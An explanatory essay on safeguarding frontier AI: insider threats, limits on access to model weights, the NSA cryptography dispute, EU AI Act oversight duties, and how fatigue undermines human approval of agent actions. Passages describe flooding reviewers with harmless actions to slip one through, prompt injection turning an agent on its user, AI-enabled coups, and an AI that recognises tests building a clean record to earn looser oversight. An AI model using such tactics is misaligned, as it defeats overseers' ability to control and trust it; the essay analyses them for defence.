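For AI systems, requiring two people only for actions that reduce control removes much of the conflict between safety and speed. Releasing weights, widening an agent's permissions or switching off its monitoring should take two people, but one person should be able to stop the agent. A mistaken stop wastes time and money, and a disloyal employee could use the power to disrupt work, but the company can usually restart an agent, whereas it cannot recall stolen weights.

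Some emergencies require someone to gain access quickly, for example to repair the monitoring itself. A company can let one person do so on condition that the system immediately alerts others, records the session and cuts off access after a few minutes unless a second person approves an extension. Insiders and attackers will then have a reason to invent emergencies, as the caller in Hofling's experiment did. The exception therefore has to be narrow enough that one person cannot finish copying the weights before somebody answers the alert. Limits on how fast data can leave the system help by giving that person time to arrive.

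## Does it help to let fewer people reach the system?

Two-person control makes it harder for someone with access to misuse it, and a company can also give fewer people access. If each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the company, cutting the number who could do serious harm alone from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance that any of them will do so from 63% to about 5%. But the other 950 may no longer see what the 50 are doing.

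### How many people need the weights?

Plans to restrict access often start from five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing more than 30 experts. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should also stop most professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds most operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 adds most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

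RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2, and says reducing the number of authorised people is a critical part of level 3. It suggests the limits in the table below. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that one person in a thousand becomes an insider threat.

| Kind of access | Most people allowed | Chance of at least one insider |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 | 9.5% |
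| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | 4.9% |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | 2.0% |

These limits are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls much further, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Giving fewer people access may not reduce the chance of an insider, because each person who keeps it may become more likely to betray the company. An intelligence service can concentrate its recruiting on them. If a company cuts the group from 100 people to 20, and the extra attention makes each of them five times as likely to betray it, the chance of at least one insider stays at 9.5%. In that case, the cut helps only if the company uses it to supervise and support 20 people better than it could 100.

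A smaller group gives a con artist fewer targets, but it may make carelessness worse. If ten people share 200 access requests a day instead of 100 people, each handles 20 instead of two, which makes approval fatigue more likely.

### Using the weights without being able to take them

Many people who work with a model never need to copy its weights, so RAND recommends that even authorised staff access them only through interfaces that make copying difficult. It describes three ways to do this.

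One way to limit access is to offer only functions that the security team has checked. Ordinary users, for example, can send text and get text back. The team needs to check these functions carefully, because a function that reads out a single model weight may look harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly to get all the weights.

The second lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data can leave the server, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A thief may not need all of it, since a model still works fairly well when each weight is stored less precisely, and even part of a model may be dangerous. RAND therefore advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, which cuts the time to about 29 years. It also mentions a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a limit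 of, say, 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers conspired, they could take 100 gigabytes in two months, so the quotas protect the model only if most researchers are honest or the company also limits the total.

The third is a secure room, where people can work freely on computers with no outside connection, but can't bring storage devices in or out. Volkov and colleagues propose such rooms for outside auditors, modelled on those used by intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry. Visitors hand over their phones, guards protect the entrance, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. Visitors can still leave with what they remember, but they can't memorise a terabyte of data. Volkov and colleagues expect the rooms to be worthwhile if companies put them in universities and cities with many AI researchers. They don't know whether the inconvenience would cut productivity by 20%, 50%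 or 90%.

They also suggest a cheaper measure, a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection that only displays work done on the company's own computers. The company can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. Someone at home could still photograph the screen, but would need an enormous number of photographs to copy a model.

These barriers work against a thief, an honest employee whom a thief has deceived, and someone who would otherwise leave a copy in the wrong place. They don't stop an authorised researcher from sabotaging the model without taking anything. They also hinder useful work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it would not work under the first two arrangements.

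### Permissions that fit the task and expire

The principle of least privilege is that each person should have only the permissions their work requires. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* applies it to model weights by tying access to a person's role. At level 3, RAND also wants permissions to expire unless someone renews them, as in Anthropic's 2023 design. Expiry guards against privilege creep and stolen passwords.

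Least privilege can also make a careless approval harmless. If a coding agent has no permission to delete branches on the shared server, its attempt to delete one will fail even if an engineer clicks "allow" without reading the command. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed, auditable permissions for AI agents third among priorities in AI security, well above stricter checks on staff.

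A disloyal employee can still misuse the permissions the job requires. And if a company sets permissions too narrowly, people constantly have to ask for more. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so the company may only have shifted the approval fatigue to whoever answers them.

### Background checks and clearances

A company can more thoroughly investigate the people who need dangerous permissions. A commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the US government's security clearance process, which also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The process may include a polygraph test, and lying can have legal consequences. AI companies could use the full process for researchers in sensitive roles, or borrow parts of it, such as checks for links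 to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance.

Such checks address disloyalty and some weaknesses that make people easy to coerce, like debt. They do very little about carelessness or deception, since a loyal person with no debts can still skim a prompt or believe a liar.

Because most known insiders turned after they were hired, later checks matter at least as much as the first. RAND recommends that companies at level 3 screen people with access to weights every six months. Someone who turns at a random moment would then have an average of three months before the next check. Gekker and colleagues warn that an insider could steal years of research in minutes. Regular screening is more likely to catch a slow change, such as growing debts, than a sudden decision to steal.

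Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented people. The rules can also create single points of failure, for instance when only one cleared person knows how to repair a system. Questions about foreign contacts burden researchers with family abroad the most, and questions about mental health could discourage people from getting treatment.

Much of this was still a proposal when the agenda appeared in July 2026. Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI companies could reach RAND's level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private investment. They expected level 5 to take at least five years and to need active help from national security agencies. In December, Tothemaonline's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου* ("Alarm over internet security") mentioned a Financial Times report of gaps in how OpenAI and Anthropic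 protect their advanced models from state espionage.

### Models for vetted users only

People can use a model to do harm without access to its weights, so developers also restrict who may use the riskiest models. Anthropic, for example, limited the release of Mythos Preview, and the model's later results make that caution easy to understand. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

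OpenAI has restricted particular abilities instead of a whole model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI already had a programme that vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

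Vetting users keeps out strangers with bad intentions, but it does not stop an approved user from sharing access, as the contractor in the Mythos Preview case reportedly did. Even a small number of partner organisations can give many people access. If 40 organisations each admit 25 employees, the system has 1,000 users, and the developer may know none of them personally.

### The dispute over cryptography research

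In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict their cryptography research. It wanted only tightly defined teams to do this research, in close coordination with the agency, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The agency was also considering stronger rules. Reuters reported in *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-La NSA américaine envisage d'imposer des restrictions aux travaux de cryptographie* that these might include government clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a requirement to tell the NSA first about any significant discovery. It cited two unnamed sources and could not establish whether the rules would be binding. The US government often requires clearances for contractors' secret work, but has rarely used them to restrict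 theoretical science.

In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this argument as a sign that the companies were still running tests. Reuters' sources, however, had said that Anthropic suspended such research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request. Both accounts may be true if the suspensions covered only some of the work.

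A small team reduces the chance that a careless or disloyal researcher will reveal a method, but someone else could still discover it. Two rival companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third probably could too. Secrecy is therefore most useful for gaining time to replace the vulnerable cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027.

Keeping research within a small team also makes mistakes harder to find. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours. The improved attack on AES is harder to check. Even if a computer verifies a proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that public use of AI to look for weaknesses will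 give people well-founded confidence in the new standards. Governments can invite a few outside experts into a closed team, and a senior British official did confirm that the latest discovery was valid, but a few invited experts can't replace a whole field looking for errors.

### What the excluded people might have noticed

Colleagues sometimes notice an insider before the security team does. According to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that ended in a conviction for taking an employer's data. The figure leaves out insiders nobody caught, and people who notice such behaviour may not report it. Still, a company that gives fewer people access may also lose some of these witnesses.

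Suppose that only people with access are in a position to notice an insider, and that each of them independently notices and reports the insider in time with some fixed probability. With one person in a thousand turning, the chance that the group contains an insider whom nobody reports is roughly:

| Each colleague's chance of noticing and reporting | 50 people with access | 10 people with access |
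|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The group of ten is much safer if colleagues rarely notice anything, but the group of 50 is slightly safer if they are fairly observant, because 49 potential witnesses outweigh the greater chance of having an insider. Real colleagues tend to notice or miss the same signs, which weakens the case for the larger group. The calculation also assumes that a warning comes in time, which is more likely with sabotage that lasts months than with a theft that takes one night.

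A small group is even worse at exposing wrongdoing by its own leaders. An executive can choose ten people who won't object, and nobody else will know there was anything to object to. At level 4, RAND recommends that all employees know how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior official is involved. That only helps if employees can see enough to become suspicious.

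### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can provide some of the scrutiny that is lost when only a small internal group can reach the system, but they need access too. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access in a Google-supported project for the British defence institute RUSI, for which they consulted 39 experts. At the lowest level, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings and may be able to adjust it with further training. The highest level includes the weights, the training data and the developer's own documents.

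Giving evaluators more access allows a more thorough evaluation but increases the risk of theft or tampering. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but doesn't define the term. Hurel and colleagues found that developers still decide case by case how much access to give, and they cite research showing that some developers give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

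RAND's level 4 would conflict with the highest level of evaluation, because level 4 never lets third parties reach the weights. Better interfaces could resolve part of the conflict. RAND suggests one for trusted researchers that returns gradients without revealing the weights. Gradients measure how a model's output would change if its input changed, and an evaluator who had them would learn far more than from the model's answers alone. For work that requires the weights themselves, a company would have to make an exception to RAND's rule and let evaluators into a secure room.

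Evaluators' access should also end when their work does. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and regular checks for unused accounts. These measures protect the company against accounts left open by mistake, but not against an evaluator who misuses access while it is valid.

### Power in a few hands

Restricting access to a very capable AI system also determines who can use its power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could let a small group seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those people, their cooperation may no longer be needed. The danger grows if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, or can secretly make the systems loyal to them.

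*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without outsiders noticing. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some. If these systems rapidly speed up a company's research, its leaders could gain enormous power before any government or competitor knew what the systems could do.

Both arguments depend on AI that could replace large numbers of skilled and loyal people, so they are stronger as warnings about future systems than as objections to restricting access to today's weights. Unrestricted access is also dangerous, since a copy without safeguards would be useful to criminals, hostile states and perhaps people planning a coup. The concern about power is therefore a good reason to ask who chooses the small group and who can find out what its members do, but a poor reason to leave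 weights unprotected.

The same questions apply when the small group answers to a government. If companies had to tell the NSA first about weaknesses in cryptography, the agency could warn the public early, but it also breaks codes, so it would have a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios story, reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knows and occasionally slows their development.

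### Separating the right to inspect from the right to act

A company can let only a few people copy or change a model while allowing many more to see what those few do. Suppose ten people have access to the weights, another 40 can only read the records of their work, and each person has a 0.1% chance of being a malicious insider. If each of an insider's 49 colleagues has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting them, the chance of an unreported insider with access is about 0.08%. It would be 0.4% if all 50 people had access, and 0.6% if the ten were watched only by each other. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because misconduct is likely harder to recognise from records than from working together.

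Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because it allows someone to plant a hidden fault or remove safeguards. People who can only read the internals can't do either. But anyone who can read all the weights can copy them, so Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft from read-only access as high. An inspector should therefore see records and test results by default, and examine the weights only through a restricted interface or in a secure room.

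RAND's level 4 has a similar arrangement for changes to the software that controls access to the weights. Each change has to wait for a period such as 24 hours, so that several people can see it and block it if it looks malicious. Without the wait, an attacker who took over two employees' computers at night could propose a change from one and approve it from the other before anyone woke up. The system also keeps logs that nobody can edit afterwards.

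Stix and colleagues propose a similar division for a company's internal use of advanced models. Staff members' level of access would depend on their need and possibly their security clearance. A dedicated team would monitor how they use the systems, and a separate board would supervise decisions about deploying them. The company would also share information about the systems' capabilities and safeguards with selected government agencies, so that knowledge of them would not depend entirely on the people in charge.

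Inspectors need a way to act on what they find, or their reports may go unread, as the records of Robert Hanssen's searches did at the FBI. The safest powers to give them are the powers to delay a change, stop a system and report to someone outside the company. A mistaken or malicious inspector could disrupt the work, but could not use these powers to take the model or turn it to another purpose.

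## Can law and better design make overseers reliable?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. This duty falls on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Neither can meet it just by assigning someone to watch a screen, but the Act is more precise about what the overseer must be able to do than about how well they must do it.

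### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, the article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

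- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies, faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

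These duties deal well with overseers who lack the power to act, such as the people Cummings described who could watch an autonomous vehicle but not prevent a crash. They do less to keep overseers attentive. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong but still usually followed it when it contradicted their instruments, so being aware of automation bias is evidently not enough to overcome it. Article 14 also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors and does not require anyone to measure that rate, so a company could train its staff and install a stop button without learning how often they press it when they should.

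Most coding agents probably fall outside the article. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control, and whether a system falls under it depends on the purpose its provider intends. An agent meant to tidy up a software team's branches has no such purpose.

### A duty that has not started

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. High-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists deadlines of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

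According to *EU AI Act News*, a law firm's update on Mondaq, EU lawmakers postponed the rules to allow time for technical standards and other support. The update adds that systems already in service on the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and that the position of public authorities is unclear. Some guidance already exists, including a guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

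### Green's objection

Green (2021, revised 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can oversee the algorithms, when the evidence suggests they cannot. He also found that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check reassures the public without fixing anything. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause.

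One practical reason for the first flaw is that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan. The university's Ford School quotes him in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

His alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages. The agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews that justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

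The first stage would have required a test of approval prompts, something like Anthropic's experiment with testers, before anyone relied on them. A catch rate of 13.6% would have been a good reason to look for another safeguard. The second stage is harder to apply to a private company choosing a coding tool, because the company has no electorate. In either case, one approval might not be enough, because an overseer's catch rate can fall as the system improves and dangers become rarer. Evidence from before the launch would therefore need renewing.

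### In defence of a legal duty

The AI Act avoids some of what Green criticises. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot offer a human check in place of a sound system. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so companies can't escape the rules by adding a person. The guidelines also treat several AI agents that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system, which prevents a company from splitting a decision into harmless-looking parts.

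A legal duty also shifts work to the parties who can do it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are told to check everything but have almost no means of doing so. A user cannot add a stop button to someone else's product, and a provider in a hurry might leave it out if the law did not require one.

These are good arguments for having the duty, but they do not answer Green's first point. Giving someone authority, training and a stop button makes good oversight possible but does not show that it happens. The word "effectively" in Article 14 may let regulators ask for proof. If the technical standards now being prepared required providers to test oversight with real overseers, and to report how many dangerous outputs the overseers caught and how many harmless ones they refused, the Act would come close to Green's first stage.

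### Asking less often

Design remedies start from the idea that a reviewer's attention is limited. The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers fewer questions. A company can decide in advance what an agent may do alone and use approval prompts only for everything else.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes limiting how many reviews one person may handle in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people try to keep up with the agents. The company would check whether the limit is right by tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent.

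Fewer prompts would probably help, but only modestly, since even Anthropic's fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

### The capacity model

If the reviewer is asked less often, some dangerous actions will run without anyone seeing them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to weigh that risk against the risk of tiring the reviewer. An automated guard gives every action a risk score *s* from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold θ run automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more questions.

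The person's reliability, *r*, is the probability that they stop a dangerous action when they review it. It depends on ℓ, the number of reviews they have done so far, and on their capacity *C*, the number they can do before they tire:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Up to *C* reviews, the person catches everything. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

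Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 20. Suppose also that the guard is fairly good at ranking actions by risk, so that the 20 riskiest include 7 of the dangerous ones, the 40 riskiest include 9, and the 60 riskiest include all 10. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's day, the expected results are:

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions the reviewer never sees | Dangerous actions the reviewer approves | Total that take effect |
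|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Asking the reviewer about 40 actions is safest. Going from 60 questions to 100 only tires the reviewer, because the guard has already found all ten dangers by then.

That result depends on how well the guard ranks actions. If it ranked them at random, the 40 it sent would contain only 4 dangerous ones on average, and about 6.4 of the 10 dangerous actions would take effect. Sending every action for review would then be better, because even a tired reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see. The result also assumes a single reviewer who never rests. Five people with 20 reviews each would catch all ten dangerous actions in this model, so a company that can afford more reviewers doesn't need to send fewer actions for review.

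Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that he had written or chosen to be difficult and labelled himself. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

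An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compared two guards, again with a capacity of 25. With the guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. With the guard that sent 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either guard. Asking the reviewer less often means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but it doesn't stop the attack, which is another reason to limit how fast an agent may send requests.

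Nobody has tested the model on people. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and any curve that falls steeply enough will produce a best rate below 100% if the guard can rank risks. He acknowledges this and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier research. Two assumptions are especially unrealistic. The model treats a fresh reviewer as perfect, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers missed most of what they saw. It also assumes that two thirds of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, which is far more than in ordinary work. The model is a good reason to stop assuming that more prompts mean more safety, but a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to send.

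Even the labels that mark actions as safe or risky are open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

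### Letting an automated check go first

Many companies now have software examine every action an AI system takes and send people only the doubtful ones. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and the software flags 50, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer has a twentieth of the work. Dangerous actions are also no longer rare among those the reviewer sees, making up nearly one in five instead of one in a hundred.

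If the reviewer refuses 80% of the dangerous cases they see, 1.8 of the nine will take effect, along with the one that the check did not flag, making 2.8 in all. If the company blocked everything the check flagged, only one dangerous action would take effect, but the 41 harmless actions it flagged would be blocked too. A person who can only release flagged actions therefore cannot make the system safer than the check alone. They can let through useful work that the check would have stopped, but they may also make the system much less safe. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the overreach that a model had correctly referred to them, and at that rate about five of the ten dangerous actions would take effect.

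The larger problem is that people see only what the machine flags, so an attacker only has to get past the machine. The machine may also miss the cases that people would handle best, such as a deletion that is technically ordinary but that the user never meant to allow.

A company can also send reviewers a random sample of the actions that the check passed, so that they have a chance to see what it missed. If it samples 2%, reviewers in the example get 19 more cases. A one-time attack has only a 2% chance of being sampled, so sampling is nearly useless against a single disaster. But if the same kind of dangerous action gets past the check 100 times, the chance that at least one reaches a person is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The sampled cases should look the same as the flagged ones, or reviewers will soon learn which ones they can approve without careful review.

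### Reviewing plans and finished batches

One decision can also cover many actions. A user may approve a plan before the agent starts, or the agent may finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend presenting changes together because related actions are easier to judge side by side. An engineer who sees a list of twelve branches marked for deletion, with their owners' names, is more likely to notice a colleague's work than one who sees a single command that selects branches by pattern.

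Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they approve. The agent may also depart from an approved plan without the user noticing. Software can help by comparing each action with the plan and prompting the user again only when the two differ.

In batch review, the reviewer sees the work only after the agent has done it, so the review protects only what the company can still undo. The agent should make its changes in a copy of the system, and they should reach the real one only after approval. Batches also need to be small enough to read, because a night's work by several agents may be as hard to review properly as a day of single approval prompts.

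### Planting test cases

Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A company can test the people who review approval prompts in the same way, by planting commands in the prompts, provided that approving one does no damage. Anthropic's vendor prevented damage by changing only the text on the screen.

Planted cases provide the evidence that Green wants, because the company knows the right answer to each. A reviewer who catches all of 29 planted cases has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90% for dangers of that kind (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). Showing a rate of at least 99% would take 299 cases without a miss. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Experts judge these with plenty of time, and the company compares their verdicts with what reviewers decide under a normal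 workload. The difference measures how much accuracy reviewers lose because of the workload.

The tests may also improve performance by making dangerous actions less rare. In the earlier calculation of how an overseer sets a threshold for refusing, an overseer who minimises mistakes misses 90% of dangerous actions when these make up 1% of the total. Adding 100 planted cases to every 1,000 real prompts raises the share to 10%. The overseer's best threshold then falls from 3.3 to 2.1, and they miss 54%. Of the ten dangerous actions in every 1,000 real prompts, about 5.4 get through instead of 9. The overseer also needlessly refuses about 18 of the 990 harmless actions, up from fewer than one, and spends time on the tests.

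Planting test commands works only while reviewers can't tell them from real dangers. If every planted command is a crude attempt to wipe a disk, reviewers will learn to catch that kind of attack. An attacker will try something else, and the company will be reassured by a score that doesn't measure whether reviewers would catch it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss tests a break, a different task or retraining. They would also watch for subtler signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers also start to game a measure once they know it affects their careers, and they can easily leave a prompt open for a minute without reading it.

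### Deliberate friction

Designers usually try to make a decision quick. For dangerous actions, Mitchell and colleagues want the opposite, and describe several ways to make people think before they approve:

- The reviewer records their own view before seeing what the agent recommends.
- The reviewer answers a question, such as what assumption the approval depends on.
- The reviewer chooses between several courses of action instead of accepting or rejecting one.

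The first of these would have helped the engineer with the old branches. If they had listed the branches they wanted deleted before seeing the agent's list, the extra names would have stood out. Recording a view first also prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

A short delay after approval is another kind of friction. If an approved command ran only after ten seconds, an engineer who noticed a mistake just after clicking could cancel the command. Fleck and Mitroff's observers often seemed to notice their mistakes just after responding.

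Friction loses its effect if a company uses it everywhere. Thirty extra seconds on each of 100 daily prompts would add 50 minutes to the day, and people would soon type the same meaningless answer every time. Adding it to only the five most dangerous prompts would take two and a half minutes. Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how much friction would improve the review of agents' actions. They cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them less reliant on AI, so companies that compete for users have a reason to leave friction out.

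### Rotation and practice

Reviewers can take turns, move between reviewing and other work, or do the same task with AI on some days and without it on others. The best evidence for such rotation comes from Mackworth, who found that half-hour breaks restored attention. Much of the decline in attention in his kind of task came within the first half hour, so a company that wanted someone to watch an agent continuously might need two people for each post, swapping every 30 minutes. For approval prompts, which people handle in bursts, nobody knows the right interval.

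Rotating reviewers can leave them less familiar with the work they oversee. A new reviewer may not know, for example, that a branch with an old name holds a colleague's current work. Rotation can also mean giving more people access, which raises the chance of including a malicious insider. The company can avoid most of that risk by allowing the extra reviewers to refuse and stop actions but not perform them.

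Breaks don't restore skills that have faded over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and Reid and colleagues propose reserving some real decisions for people to make themselves. The second approach makes practice part of the job rather than a separate exercise that managers might cancel in a busy week. Both proposals are sensible given Bainbridge's account of plant operators, but neither source provides a trial showing how much practice people need to remain able to spot an agent's mistakes.

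### A reviewer with nothing to gain

An engineer who reviews their own agent's work wants that work finished. In the earlier example, the engineer had reason to accept about ten times more risk than was good for the team. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the roles so that nobody reviews work they benefit from, and would remove volume targets, which put careful reviewers at a disadvantage.

A separate reviewer can be too strict. Suppose the new reviewer takes the blame for all of the damage but feels only a tenth of the delay. On the figures in that example, they will refuse anything with more than a 0.05% chance of destruction, a limit ten times stricter than the team needs. Colleagues will then look for ways to avoid the review. An organisation therefore has to judge a separate reviewer by how often they refuse safe actions as well as by how often they approve harmful ones.

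The outsider also doesn't know what the engineer meant by the instruction. For routine work, that knowledge probably matters more than independence. For actions that could do lasting damage, the engineer can write down what they intended, and a separate reviewer can check whether the action matches it. Article 26 does not require this separation, and a deployer can satisfy its wording with a competent, trained and well-supported overseer even if that person's bonus depends on approving quickly.

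Mitchell and colleagues point out that role separation, breaks, rotation and planted tests keep working even when the reviewer's judgement is poor. Friction does not, because a tired person can answer a probing question as carelessly as they click "allow". A company that can afford only a few of these measures therefore has reason to begin with those that don't rely on the reviewer being alert.

### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

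Singapore brought AI researchers, companies and government institutes together in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. The principle on human oversight is that people cannot approve every step of a long task and should instead make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

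Developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers should choose a mix of approval prompts, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. When one agent hands work to others, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. The controls for pausing or shutting down an agent should run outside its own reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them, and someone should be able to reverse what it has already done.

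These recommendations fit the evidence on fatigue well. However, they mostly describe what leading companies have begun to do, and they come with no measurements of how many dangerous actions the arrangements stop. The Consensus also lists checking AI overseers as an unsolved research problem, so human reviewers cannot yet simply trust the AI assistance it recommends.

Its most debatable proposal is that a company should relax an agent's approval requirements as the agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable for preventing accidents, because an agent that has handled 10,000 deletions correctly will probably handle the next one correctly. But it is risky against an adversary. Jia Tan earned control of XZ Utils through two years of good work, and an AI system that can tell when it is being tested could build up a clean record in the same way. A prompt injection can also turn an agent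 with a perfect record against its user in a single step. A company could limit the danger by relaxing approval only for actions it could undo if the agent proved hostile.
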